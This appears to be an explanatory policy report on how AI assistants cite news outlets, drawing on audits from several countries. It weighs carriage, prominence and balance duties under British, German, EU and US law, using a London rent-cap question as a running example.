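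*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 2,267 Canadian news stories in English and French. Web search was off, so the models could use only what they had learned in training. They knew at least something about 74% of the stories that predated the end of their training, but 92% of the answers showing such knowledge gave no source. When the models did credit an outlet, they most often named the public broadcaster, CBC News, which received 238 of the 761 credits, compared with 93 for the Globe and Mail, 10 for the Toronto Star and 1 for the Montreal Gazette. Grok gave 95% of these credits, so the ranking mostly reflects one model.

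Bridgman and Owen then turned search on and asked the assistants questions about 140 articles published in February 2026. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the share of answers naming it ranged from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. The assistants are therefore able to name outlets, and the low figure for ordinary questions is a result of product design.

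In August 2026, the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) published *AI Information Map*, a study of Hungary that tested the free versions of ten assistants. The assistants answered 20 questions in English and Hungarian, each in about 8,000 phrasings. MJRC collected about 320,000 answers, but its percentages come from a coded sample of 400, with 40 per assistant. The websites of EU institutions together received 4.7% of citations, followed by Reuters with 3.7%, Wikipedia with 2.7% and Telex, the leading Hungarian newsroom, with 2.4%. Almost three-quarters of citations went to 1,791 outlets outside the top fifteen.

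Hungary looks far less concentrated than Britain, partly because MJRC counted every kind of source and pooled all ten assistants. Individual assistants drew on a narrower range. ChatGPT took nearly a third of its citations from EU institutions and Reuters and cited 138 outlets in all, compared with 518 for Mistral's assistant. DeepSeek's third most common source was TASS, the Russian state news agency. The sources an assistant uses may also vary by country. In Germany, ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and AI Overviews leaned more on government and civil society, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, which summarises a study of 675 queries by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation.

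The evidence from France is more recent. Google extended AI Overviews to French-language queries only on 22 July 2026, according to Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*. A month later, BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reported on The Black Room's analysis of 25,000 queries on Google France. Celebrity and women's magazines were the most cited press titles, and the overviews cited Wikipedia more often than all French titles combined. By contrast, White (2026), in *ChatGPT-Generated Audience*, relays a finding by *La Revue des médias* that the newspaper Le Monde gets a far larger audience from ChatGPT than other French titles do.

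Local newspapers fare worst. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports a study by Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI answers, which asked five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities. ChatGPT cited national newspapers almost as often as local ones, 18.8% against 21.2%, and only one local title, Wales Online, was among its top 20 news sources. On crime, police forces' own websites appeared in 95.9% of answers. Searchable has a commercial interest in publishers' worries about visibility, but Bridgman and Owen found a similar pattern in Canada, where the models almost never mentioned the regional papers of Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver.

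### Comparisons with search and other routes to news

A list of the outlets that assistants cite most does not show that assistants narrow the range of news, because people who use search engines or go directly to news sites also favour certain outlets. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, Nielsen compared IPPR's results with British data from 2017. Nielsen calculated an HHI, the concentration index used above for market shares, from the ten leading brands' shares of each tool's references. In the 2017 data, direct visits to news sites were more concentrated than online news reached through search, aggregators or social media. All four tools were more concentrated than direct visits and far more concentrated than the other routes. In AI Overviews, the BBC's 41% alone contributes 1,681 points, close to the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Nielsen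 adds that Nikos Smyrnaios and Olivier Koch, using a somewhat different method, obtained results of around 2,000 for France.

As Nielsen acknowledges, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what real people read, while IPPR's come from test prompts. IPPR also gave every query the same weight, although real users ask more about the topics that interest them. The data were collected more than eight years apart, and search users' habits may have changed in that time.

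In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News over the same week in May 2025. Every evening, they asked each model for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, and ran the same topics through Google News. Google News showed an average of 19.8 outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini returned almost as many links as Google News over the week (1,657 against 1,677), but its links led to 127 websites and Google News's led to 291, so shorter lists cannot explain its narrower range. Newer models have since replaced all three, and few people ask an assistant for just a list of ten articles.

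A third comparison, *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), uses monthly estimates of visits to 8,082 media websites from 2022 to 2025, supplied by the analytics company SEMrush. In 2025, visits from ordinary search had an HHI of 57, while visits from assistants ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity, so assistants were three to eight times as concentrated as search. Even 475, the HHI of 21 equally popular sites, is far below Nielsen's levels. But this sample includes academic journals and campaign groups as well as newspapers, and traffic from many thousands of users covers far more subjects than 100 queries do. Together, the three studies are good evidence that assistants concentrate attention more than search does, but they don't establish how much more.

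The two studies that rated outlets' politics had conflicting results for Claude, though both used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Minici and colleagues counted links in answers from a single model over a week and found that Claude showed slightly more right-leaning outlets than Google News did. Zhou and colleagues counted visits over a year and found that Claude sent its users to a more left-leaning mix of outlets than any other assistant did. Visits also depend on who uses Claude and what they click. A regulator who relied on either study alone could easily mislabel Claude's political leaning.

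### Publishers that block crawlers

Publishers partly determine which news outlets assistants draw on. They can use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers, or automated programs, may collect. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies have promised it.

The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, and how often each tool cited it in the British audit depended on how the tool handled that block. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it. Perplexity did, and the BBC had threatened to sue the company over its use of BBC content. The internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get round such blocks. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and had tightened its agreements with outside crawling companies. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC more often than the other tools did, because publishers could not block them separately from ordinary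 search. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed that Google offer a separate opt-out. If the BBC opted out, AI Overviews could stop citing it.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of blocking by comparing 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity's crawlers at some point with 5,427 that never did. Visits to the two groups followed similar trends until the block, after which the blocking sites lost 46–48% of their visits from Perplexity. This is the strongest causal evidence on any of the explanations, although it covers only one assistant.

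By December 2025, 2,613 of the sites had at some point blocked ChatGPT's search crawlers, but only 484 had blocked Claude's and 271 Grok's. Sites rated highly for factual reliability made up 85–97% of those blocking each assistant, compared with about 55% of the whole sample. Newspapers and centre and centre-left outlets were also over-represented. To see which sources remained available, Zhou and colleagues weighted each site by its 2022 search traffic and removed it from an assistant's pool once it blocked that assistant. The pools left for ChatGPT and Perplexity became more concentrated, less reliable and more politically right-leaning. Those for Claude and Grok changed much less.

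When a site blocks Perplexity, the visits it loses go mostly to other sites of the same size. When the share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by ten percentage points, visits to a site that stayed open rose by about 52%. The increase was about 17% when the blocking sites matched it in reliability, and only 4% when they matched it in politics. The largest fifth of sites gained the most, and the smallest fifth gained nothing. If a large centre-left newspaper blocks Perplexity, its readers are therefore more likely to go to another large publisher than to a small site with similar politics.

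But withdrawal explains only a small part of Perplexity's concentration. The HHI of its visits rose from about 260 at launch to about 590 at the end of 2025, while the pool of sites open to it became only slightly more concentrated. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rest comes from Perplexity's selection or its users' choices.

### Licensing deals

OpenAI pays the Guardian to use its journalism in short summaries and extracts, and the Guardian is ChatGPT's leading news source in Britain. IPPR warns that if licensed publishers become more prominent, smaller and local publishers may lose out. But the audit does not show that the deal caused the Guardian's lead. The Guardian also came first in Gemini, a Google product, where the OpenAI deal is very unlikely to have helped it.

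It is also unclear whether licensing explains Le Monde's lead in ChatGPT's French audience. Le Monde has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, but OpenAI's *Global news partnerships* describes it as France's leading news outlet, so it might have come first anyway. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* examined the effect of licensing more directly by comparing ChatGPT's website with the programming interface that software developers use. Licensed outlets appeared more often on the website than through the interface, but the study found no clear or consistent pattern in the use of traditional news outlets.

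A publisher with a licence also has good reason to let the company's crawlers in, so its advantage may come from remaining available while its rivals block access. A study of citations before and after a deal could separate the effect of the licence from the effect of access, especially if the publisher had never blocked the crawler. Until someone does that study, it is reasonable to suspect that licensing influences citations, but it is not established.

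### Search ranking and language

An assistant can choose only among the pages its search returns. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) reports that ChatGPT queries one or more search engines and receives a title, an address and about 200 characters for each page. Of 58,000 addresses that ChatGPT retrieved, it listed 7,600 as sources, cited 5,000 in the text and opened only 760. An outlet that the search engine ranks low may never reach the model, and a careful article with an uninformative opening may lose out to a weaker one. RESONEO's figures show that ChatGPT depends on search results, but none of these studies changed a page's ranking to measure the effect on citations, so the size of that effect remains an inference.

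The Hungarian site Index.hu fits this explanation. When users asked which sources to trust, seven of the ten assistants advised caution about Index.hu, usually because its ownership had changed. Yet it was the tenth most cited source in the study. In MJRC's interpretation, assistants describe an outlet's reputation when asked about trust, but use whatever reporting matches the question when asked about events. Of Index.hu's 50 appearances, 47 were in answers to questions in Hungarian, mostly from the kind of user who had not asked for advice about the press.

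The effect of language is easier to establish because MJRC asked the same questions in both languages. Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the question was in Hungarian and 3.7% when it was in English. The share from English-language titles about Hungary, such as Daily News Hungary, was 2.2% for questions in Hungarian and 7.5% for questions in English. A foreign diplomat asking in English and a Budapest voter asking the same question in Hungarian therefore get accounts based on largely different reporting.

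An assistant may also search in a different language from the user's question without telling the user. In a small test of shopping questions in May 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence found that ChatGPT often turned French questions into English search queries. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the authority thought this explained the high proportion of English-language sources in the answers, but cautioned that the test was not statistically significant. If this also happens with political questions, which nobody has yet tested, French newspapers would be at a disadvantage before any ranking began.

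### Official sources in place of reporting

Nearly every audit found assistants relying heavily on official or institutional websites. In IPPR's sample, government sites supplied 23% of sources and journalism 40%. Zhou and colleagues found that newspapers received 23.6% of the visits search sent to sites in their sample, but only 6–13% of the visits assistants sent. Foundations and other organisations received 10.9% of visits from search and 22–34% of those from assistants. In Hungary, sources varied greatly by subject. EU institutions supplied 16.1% of citations on society, rights and the environment, while town halls led on culture, sport and local life. On politics, the winning party's website was among the five leading sources in Hungarian.

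Blocking probably contributes to this, since newspapers block crawlers more than other sites do. It cannot be the whole explanation, because newspapers' share was low on all five assistants, including Claude and Grok, which few publishers block. MJRC suggests that town halls do well because they publish listings in a form that machines read easily. Official pages are also free and often closely match the wording of a question. Developers may also have trained their models to prefer sources that look authoritative. The audits do not test these explanations against one another.

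This preference matters more for pluralism than a shift from one newspaper to another. A police website can give accurate burglary figures, but it is unlikely to lead with a complaint about how the police investigated the burglaries. A council's page on a housing scheme explains what the council decided, but residents' objections are more likely to be in the local paper. An answer based on the official page may be accurate and still leave out the dispute.

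### Outlets and viewpoints

Because assistants favour different outlets, someone who consults several will see a wider range than any one of them offers. In IPPR's audit of four tools, the BBC's share of links ranged from nothing to 41%, and averaged 18% with each tool weighted equally. People who rely on one assistant miss that wider range and can't easily tell which outlets are missing.

Even a perfect count of outlets would not measure the range of views. Suppose an assistant answers the London voter's question about rent caps by citing five newspapers that all reported the same study by a landlords' association. Another answer cites only a BBC article that quotes a landlord, a tenants' group and two economists who disagree. The first answer has five times as many sources but probably fewer viewpoints. Minici and colleagues infer a loss of viewpoints from a loss of outlets, the link Napoli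 questioned. This inference is more plausible for newspapers' comment pages than for news stories.

Counting links also misses some of what shapes an answer. Mistral's assistant named more outlets than any other in Hungary but gave a working link for only 12% of its sources, so readers could rarely check what those outlets had reported. In Canada, the models answered questions about thousands of stories from their training data, usually without crediting a source. The newspaper articles in that data could still influence which arguments the models presented.

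## Must-carry and prominence duties

In the British audit, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, although its news reaches more UK adults than any other provider's. A government that wanted voters to see the BBC's reporting in AI answers could adapt the duties it already places on cable companies and television platforms, which have to carry certain channels or make them easy to find. Those duties were written for distributors that pass programmes on unaltered. An assistant rewrites what it takes from an outlet, so lawmakers would first have to decide what counts as carrying the BBC.

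### Cable systems and television menus

In the United States, a 1992 law requires cable companies to transmit local broadcast stations. A system with more than twelve channels must set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations, and it must also carry local public stations. Every three years, each commercial station chooses between must-carry and negotiation. Under must-carry, the cable company has to transmit the station and neither side pays. A station that negotiates can ask for a fee, but the company can refuse to carry it. Popular stations usually negotiate, so the duty mostly helps stations that cable companies would not have paid for.

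Congress imposed must-carry duties because a single cable company served most cable households. That company competed with broadcasters for advertising, so it had a reason to drop their channels. Channel space was also limited, but the duties took up less of it than the industry had feared. When the Supreme Court reviewed the law in 1997, 94.5% of cable systems had complied without dropping any programming.

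Only a few channels can be at the top of a television menu. British law gives the first five channel numbers to public service broadcasters, and the Media Act 2024 extends this idea to apps on smart televisions and streaming sticks. Ofcom identified 15 platforms with more than 700,000 active users, according to the law firm CMS's guide *The Media Act 2024*, and their designation took effect in July 2026. Ofcom's *Prominence and accessibility on connected TV platforms* (2026), published in final form on 26 November, recommends how these platforms can give BBC iPlayer and similar apps "an appropriate degree of prominence". The broadcasters must in turn offer their apps to the platforms. They negotiate the commercial terms with the platforms, and Ofcom's guidance explains what their agreements should achieve.

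### Radio through voice assistants

Britain also has the existing rule that comes closest to covering AI assistants. The Media Act added a part to the *Communications Act 2003* on "radio selection services", which let people choose between internet radio stations and play one by spoken command. About 18% of British radio listening is now through voice-controlled devices, and broadcasters feared that the companies behind them would charge for access or send listeners elsewhere.

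Ofcom first reports on how many people use a service and how they use it. A minister can then designate the service, but only if its use for radio is significant. Ofcom's *Designation of Radio Selection Services* (2025), finalised in March 2026, recommended designating Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. The threshold was again 700,000 UK users, and the three services accounted for about 95% of people who listen to internet radio by voice.

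The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) then had to decide whether an assistant rebuilt on generative AI was still the same service. Its *Consultation on the designation of Radio Selection Services* (2026) concluded that Alexa+ was an upgrade of Alexa, because users kept the same terms and much the same experience, and the software connections that play the radio had not changed. DCMS expected to treat Google's move to Gemini the same way. The minister confirmed the designations on 12 November 2026, and RadioToday's *Alexa and Siri face new rules to protect UK radio* (2026) reports that they include Alexa+ and Gemini. From April 2027, at least two generative AI assistants will have a carriage duty in Britain, though only when they play the radio.

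A station qualifies if the BBC or an Ofcom licensee runs it, its online stream matches its broadcast apart from the advertisements, and it has asked Ofcom to list it. It does not have to broadcast news. The assistant's provider must take all reasonable steps to play a listed station when a listener asks for it. The provider cannot charge the station, interrupt the stream, or play anything first except a brief identification and any advertisements the station has agreed to. A station can choose how the assistant plays its stream, such as through the station's own app, but the listener's preferences override that choice.

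Ofcom consulted from 14 September to 9 November 2026 on a draft code of practice that details these duties. RadioToday's *Ofcom proposes smart speaker rules for radio* (2026) reports that an assistant that hears an unclear request should use the listener's location, earlier requests and alternative station names, or ask what the listener meant. New stations should normally become available within a month, and platforms could not demand listener data or advertising slots in return. The code is voluntary, but a provider that follows it counts as complying with the law, while one that uses another method has to show that it works. Ofcom expects to issue the final code in spring 2027 and may give platforms three months to comply.

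This duty works because the listener has already chosen a station. Anybody can test compliance by saying "play LBC" and listening to what plays. The duty does not apply when someone asks what is happening to rents, because they have not named a station. The new rules on advertising have the same limit. They stop Amazon from putting its own advertisement before a station the listener asked for, but not from giving paid suggestions to a listener who has not chosen one. According to PPC Land's *UK forces Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant to carry radio streams ad-free*, Amazon sells sponsored suggestions that Alexa+ gives when a viewer asks what to watch.

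Ministers can extend the duties by regulation, after a review by Ofcom and votes in both Houses of Parliament. They could add rules for stations of "a particular sort", defined by content or provider, which might cover a request to "play the news". But these powers concern radio, so Parliament would need to pass another law to cover written answers. The most direct equivalent would be a duty to use an outlet's own reporting when the user asks for that outlet by name. This would probably change little, because assistants in the Canadian tests already named the outlet in most answers when testers named it and asked for citations.

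### German and European rules

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty goes further because one of its rules applies before the user has chosen an outlet. The rule covers "media intermediaries", which are services with at least a million monthly users in Germany that gather, select and present other people's journalism. They must publish their main selection criteria. If they have particularly strong influence over an outlet's visibility, they cannot systematically depart from those criteria without good reason or use criteria that unfairly obstruct the outlet.

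This rule gives no outlet a right to appear. A developer could make its assistant favour short pages over long investigations if it disclosed the preference, applied it to every outlet and had a defensible reason for it. The rule also may not cover assistants, because its definition excludes services that combine the material into an overall offering of their own, and a developer could argue that a written answer is such an offering. A regulator could reply that an assistant that lists its sources is still selecting and presenting them. Even if the rule applies, enforcement would be hard because it normally depends on a complaint from the outlet, and an outlet cannot see the private answers that leave it out.

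A separate German rule on public value requires television interfaces to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private services that the regulators judge to make a special contribution to diversity. The criteria include the amount of news and regional coverage, the share of original production and the number of trained staff. A spoken menu can count as an interface, but only if it gives an overview of services from which the user can pick one, so an assistant's answer about rents does not count.

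Article 20 of the European Media Freedom Act lets users choose which media services are prominent. From May 2027, devices and interfaces that control access to programmes must let people easily change the settings, including the defaults, and must clearly show who provides each service. A viewer could then move a preferred news app to the top of the screen. Because the article covers programmes, it may apply to an assistant built into a television but probably not to ChatGPT answering a typed question. If lawmakers extended the idea to written answers, users could tell an assistant which newspapers to consult first. That would help readers who already know what they want, but most people leave default settings alone, and some would use the control to exclude outlets they disagree with.

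EU telecoms law also allows a country to impose must-carry rules on a network only if a significant number of the network's users rely on it as their principal means of receiving radio and television. This test does not legally apply to assistants, but it is sensible to borrow it. By the Digital News Report's figures, perhaps one in ten people who use a chatbot for news each week would count as reliant. That is weak support for a general carriage duty now, although the figure could be much higher among young people.

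### The British green paper

In June 2026 the British government published proposals for the next round of media law in a green paper, a consultation document that comes before any bill. *Watch this Space* (DCMS, 2026) says that AI summaries weaken publishers' brands, traffic and income because they aim to satisfy readers' need for information instead of leading them to the publisher. It also cites BBC research in which 51% of AI answers to questions about the news had significant problems.

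The green paper's prominence proposals, however, do not cover assistants. One would require social media platforms, and potentially video-sharing platforms, to make trustworthy news easy to find. Another would make public service programmes easier to find on video platforms such as YouTube. For AI, the green paper relies mainly on labelling, detection tools and competition measures. But it says that any scheme for news should be able to evolve with "technology and AI advancement", so a later bill could go further.

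Even for social media, the details are undecided. *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that one option is to put approved publishers at the top of results when people search a platform for news. The minister, Ian Murray, said the government would first ask companies to do this voluntarily. In the green paper, the government also asks whether prominence should be permanent or limited to crises, and whether users should be able to switch it off. A platform can comply by moving an article up a feed, but an assistant's answer has no ranked list to rearrange, so adding assistants to the proposal's scope would not be enough to make it work for them.

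### Four ways to carry an outlet in an answer

Suppose an invented broadcaster, Northgate News, is on a statutory list and has reported that a rent cap in another city kept rents down for existing tenants but left fewer flats for newcomers. The London voter asks an assistant whether the government should cap rents. The law could require the assistant's operator to include the report in retrieval, cite it, link to it or state its findings fairly. The table shows the least an operator might do to comply with each requirement.

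| Duty | Minimal compliance |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model receives the report, and the answer does not mention it |
| Citation | "Rents are a major issue in this election, according to Northgate News." |
| Link | The same sentence, with a small icon that opens the report |
| Fair statement | "Northgate News found that a cap elsewhere held down existing tenants' rents but left fewer flats for newcomers." |

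Requiring retrieval is the cheapest option. The model has to read perhaps a thousand more words, which costs a fraction of a penny per answer, though the operator may also need a licence from Northgate. A regulator would need access to the operator's logs, because only they show which documents the model received. The operator could easily evade the duty by supplying just the headline and opening words, or by letting the model answer without searching. Retrieval may also achieve little, since RESONEO's figures show that ChatGPT opened very few of the addresses it retrieved.

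Outsiders can check citations by asking test questions many times, since answers vary, and counting the outlets named. If half of 400 independent test answers cited Northgate, the true rate would probably lie between 45% and 55%. The main drawback is that required citations take up limited space. Cable systems could usually add a station without dropping another, but a short answer has room for only a few sources. If the list had thirty outlets and each answer could cite five, an equal rotation would put each outlet in one answer in six, whether or not it had done the best reporting on rents. An operator could also comply, as in the table, by citing Northgate for something trivial.

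A link takes the operator almost no effort to produce, but it may send the user to another company's site. A program can check whether the link works and leads to the right article. In Hungary, Mistral's assistant gave working links for few of its sources, which such a test would have detected. Operators could still hide links behind icons or place them below the answer. Links also do little for a voter who doesn't click, and may not do much for publishers. The European Publishers Council, which represents large media groups, cites figures from the company Tollbit showing that traffic from chatbots is falling even as their crawlers collect more pages.

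Only the duty of fair statement guarantees that the voter learns what Northgate found. It is also the most expensive duty, because the operator would have to check answers against their sources before users see them, or accept liability for mistakes. Some errors are easy to identify, such as a wrong figure or an invented quotation. In the BBC research that DCMS cites, 19% of AI answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Emphasis is harder to judge. An answer could report both of Northgate's findings accurately, then spend three more paragraphs on the shortage of flats and none on the tenants who paid less. A regulator that ruled on this would be deciding how much weight a political argument deserves, which would bring the duty close to the balance rules for broadcasters.

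A narrower accuracy duty looks more workable as a general obligation than any of the four. An assistant that attributes a finding to an outlet would have to report it accurately and link to the article. The duty would cover every outlet equally, so nobody would have to draw up a list of trusted ones. But an operator could avoid liability by attributing less, so a regulator would have to track how often assistants name their sources as well as how accurately they report them.

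### Who would choose the outlets

The first three duties require a list of outlets, and so does the fourth if it obliges an assistant to include particular ones. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, objects that the state would then decide which news sources people see. It adds that the green paper gives no standard for judging the chosen outlets more trustworthy than the rest. CCIA's members would bear the cost of the rules, but others with different interests share the concern. *Prominence for news online* (2026), by the research firm Enders Analysis, calls quality news "extremely difficult" to define and asks who would decide what to promote.

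A government can benefit from such a list without giving orders. If a place on the list brings readers and income, an editor may hesitate before criticising the ministers who will review the criteria. Limiting prominence to crises would not remove this danger, because somebody would have to declare the crisis. The green paper's example is the riots of summer 2024. During riots, the government's response is one of the main things the public needs independent reporting on.

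According to InPublishing's *Government's prominence plans risk press freedom, warns News Media Association*, the British publishers' association warned that a newspaper outside the prominence scheme could break a story and then see a public broadcaster's version promoted instead. This could happen just as easily in an assistant's answer, and the user would see only the broadcaster's name.

The usual reply is to judge outlets by how they operate rather than what they publish. DCMS suggests starting from the definition of a "recognised news publisher" in the Online Safety Act 2023. A publisher qualifies if it mainly produces news, has different people create it under editorial control, follows a standards code, handles complaints and is based in the UK. Ofcom-licensed broadcasters that publish news also qualify. The IMA, an association of independent publishers, would rather reward outlets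 that submit to independent regulation, as its own members do. An independent body could apply either test and renew the list of qualifying outlets at fixed intervals.

Such safeguards reduce the risk of political favouritism, but they make the list longer. A broad definition admits hundreds of publishers, and an answer about rents cannot give them all prominence, so the operator would still choose among them. A list short enough to change the answer would have to exclude many legitimate newspapers, so the objection that the duty favours incumbents is strongest where the duty would be most effective. This problem does not arise for radio, because listeners choose the station and adding one to the register takes nothing away from the others.

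### Publishers that do not want carriage

A duty on assistants to carry the BBC would also conflict with the BBC's decision to block AI crawlers, because assistant operators cannot retrieve pages they are not allowed to collect. Existing law deals with unwilling suppliers in several ways. British public service broadcasters must offer their apps to the television platforms that have to carry them. American commercial stations can withhold their signal if they give up guaranteed carriage. British radio stations gain protection only if they ask for it.

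A duty to offer content to AI assistants makes some sense for a public broadcaster, because the public has already paid for the content. For a private newspaper, it would amount to a compulsory licence, and the state would have to set a price. The opt-in model used for radio avoids compulsion, but free carriage is a bad deal for a newspaper. A radio station keeps its listeners and advertisements when its stream plays on Alexa, whereas a newspaper whose investigation appears in an AI answer may lose visits to its site that would have helped pay for the work.

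Many publishers are therefore asking for stronger rights to withhold their work, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has moved in that direction. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct on the company. The designation covered AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant. By June 2026, according to DCMS, the CMA had imposed its first such rule, which is meant to give publishers transparency, attribution and choice over how Google uses their content in its AI search features. The News Media Association wants the government to support this approach instead of a prominence scheme.

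This kind of control can serve pluralism in the long run if it helps newspapers earn enough to keep reporting, but it can make answers worse in the short run. Zhou and colleagues found that blocking left ChatGPT and Perplexity with a less reliable and more concentrated pool of sources. Bargaining power is also unequal, because Google would notice the loss of the BBC but probably not the loss of a local weekly. A right to withhold works best when small publishers also have a realistic way to get paid, such as collective negotiation.

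Companies can also withdraw. CCIA points to Canada, where the Online News Act required large platforms to pay for news. Meta responded in 2023 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google kept news on its platform and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. A developer facing an expensive carriage duty might similarly switch off search for political questions. The assistant would then answer the London voter from its training data, with older information and probably no sources.

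### Free-speech limits in the United States

American courts would probably strike down most of these duties, at least if they treat an assistant's answers as its developer's speech. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the leading case on newspapers, the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that entitled candidates to a free reply when a newspaper attacked them. The Court reasoned that a forced reply took up space and money, might lead editors to avoid controversy, and interfered with their decisions about what to print.

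In 1994, the Court ruled in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* that cable companies were speakers too, but that the must-carry law did not depend on what the stations said. The government therefore only had to show that the law served an important interest without burdening speech much more than necessary. The Court upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four. It accepted that Congress had reason to protect free local television, which about 40% of households still relied on, from companies that controlled the cable into the home.

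Assistants resemble the newspaper more than the cable company. A user can open a rival assistant in seconds, whereas a cable household could not easily get a second cable connection. The Court thought viewers were unlikely to mistake a station's views for the cable company's, but an assistant presents outlets' reporting in its own words. A list of trustworthy news outlets would also be harder to defend as content-neutral than a rule covering all local stations. The retrieval duty has the best chance of surviving a legal challenge because it leaves the developer free to decide what the answer says, but that freedom also means the duty achieves little.

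*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) makes the obstacle larger. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but its majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The government cannot override those choices just to produce what it considers a better balance of views. Media pluralism rules have roughly that aim, so an American legislature would need another justification for them, such as fair competition.

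The majority did not decide how this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a company's claim might be weaker if it handed the decisions to an AI system. Developers can answer that they write detailed guidelines and train the model to follow them, much as an editor sets a house style. That argument is stronger for a deliberate policy on political questions than for a sentence about rents that nobody at the company planned.

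In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared to treat them as speech at that early stage, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision. If higher courts took the same view, Congress would have more room to require citations or fair summaries, but future governments would also find it easier to keep an argument about rents out of the answers.

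## Duties of balance within a single assistant

A balance duty concerns the range of views in an answer, wherever they come from, unlike a carriage duty, which concerns whose reporting goes into it. Regulators have placed balance duties on broadcasters since the 1940s.

### The fairness doctrine and due impartiality

In 1949 the FCC set out the fairness doctrine, which required American stations to give a reasonable amount of airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views on those issues a reasonable opportunity to be heard. Stations did not have to give opposing views equal time or air a reply in the same programme, and they could choose the speakers. The FCC intervened only if a station's coverage as a whole was unreasonable.

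The *Red Lion* case arose from a related rule on personal attacks. In 1964 a small Pennsylvania station broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook, who asked for free airtime to reply. The Supreme Court sided with Cook and put the public's right to hear different views above the broadcaster's right to choose which to air. Broadcasters warned that stations would drop controversial programmes to avoid giving away airtime. The Court thought this speculative, but said it could reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage.

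By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues, relying heavily on broadcasters' accounts of programmes they had dropped. President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, and the FCC stopped enforcing it in August 1987. "Was the Fairness Doctrine a 'Chilling Effect'?" (Hazlett and Sosa, 1997) found that the share of AM stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. That rise is consistent with the doctrine having discouraged controversy, but AM stations were also losing music listeners to FM, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute. Much of the new talk was conservative, so the amount of political debate on air grew more clearly than its range.

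British broadcasters still have a balance duty. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code requires "due impartiality" in news and in programmes about political controversy, where "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. The code does not require equal time or the inclusion of every argument, but on major matters a broadcaster must include a wide range of significant views and give each its due weight. Doing so requires judging the evidence as well as measuring airtime. In 2018 Ofcom found that the BBC's *Today* programme had broken the code because its presenter did not sufficiently challenge Lord Lawson's inaccurate claims about climate change.

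Both systems let a broadcaster achieve balance over several programmes. An assistant has no schedule, and a voter may ask it about rents only once, so giving somebody else the opposite answer does not make up for giving that voter a one-sided one. A balance duty would therefore have to apply to each answer, or at least to each conversation. The fairness doctrine's first duty, to cover controversial issues, also becomes more important, because an assistant can avoid controversy by declining to answer.

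### Four meanings of balance

To enforce such a duty, a regulator would need a property it could check in a sample of answers. The simplest is that the assistant does not take sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines two others.

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" defines three kinds of pluralism for AI models. The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is correct in this scheme if someone can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers, and a response has Overton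 pluralism if it includes them all. Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. Steerable pluralism requires a model to adopt a perspective faithfully when asked to.

A fourth standard is to treat mirrored requests alike. If an assistant writes a lively essay in favour of rent caps for one user, it should write an equally good one against them for another.

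Suppose a poll finds that 60% of voters want a rent cap, 30% oppose one, 8% would limit only increases during a tenancy, and 2% would abolish private renting. The London voter asks whether the government should cap rents.

| Standard | Behaviour that meets it |
|---|---|
| Taking no side | "That is for voters to decide. I can explain how rent caps work." |
| Overton pluralism | One answer gives the case for a cap, the case against, and the case for limiting increases during a tenancy |
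| Proportion to opinion | Out of 100 replies, 60 favour a cap, 30 oppose it, 8 favour the limited version and 2 favour abolition |
| Mirrored requests | The assistant writes a persuasive essay for or against a cap, equally well, for whoever asks |

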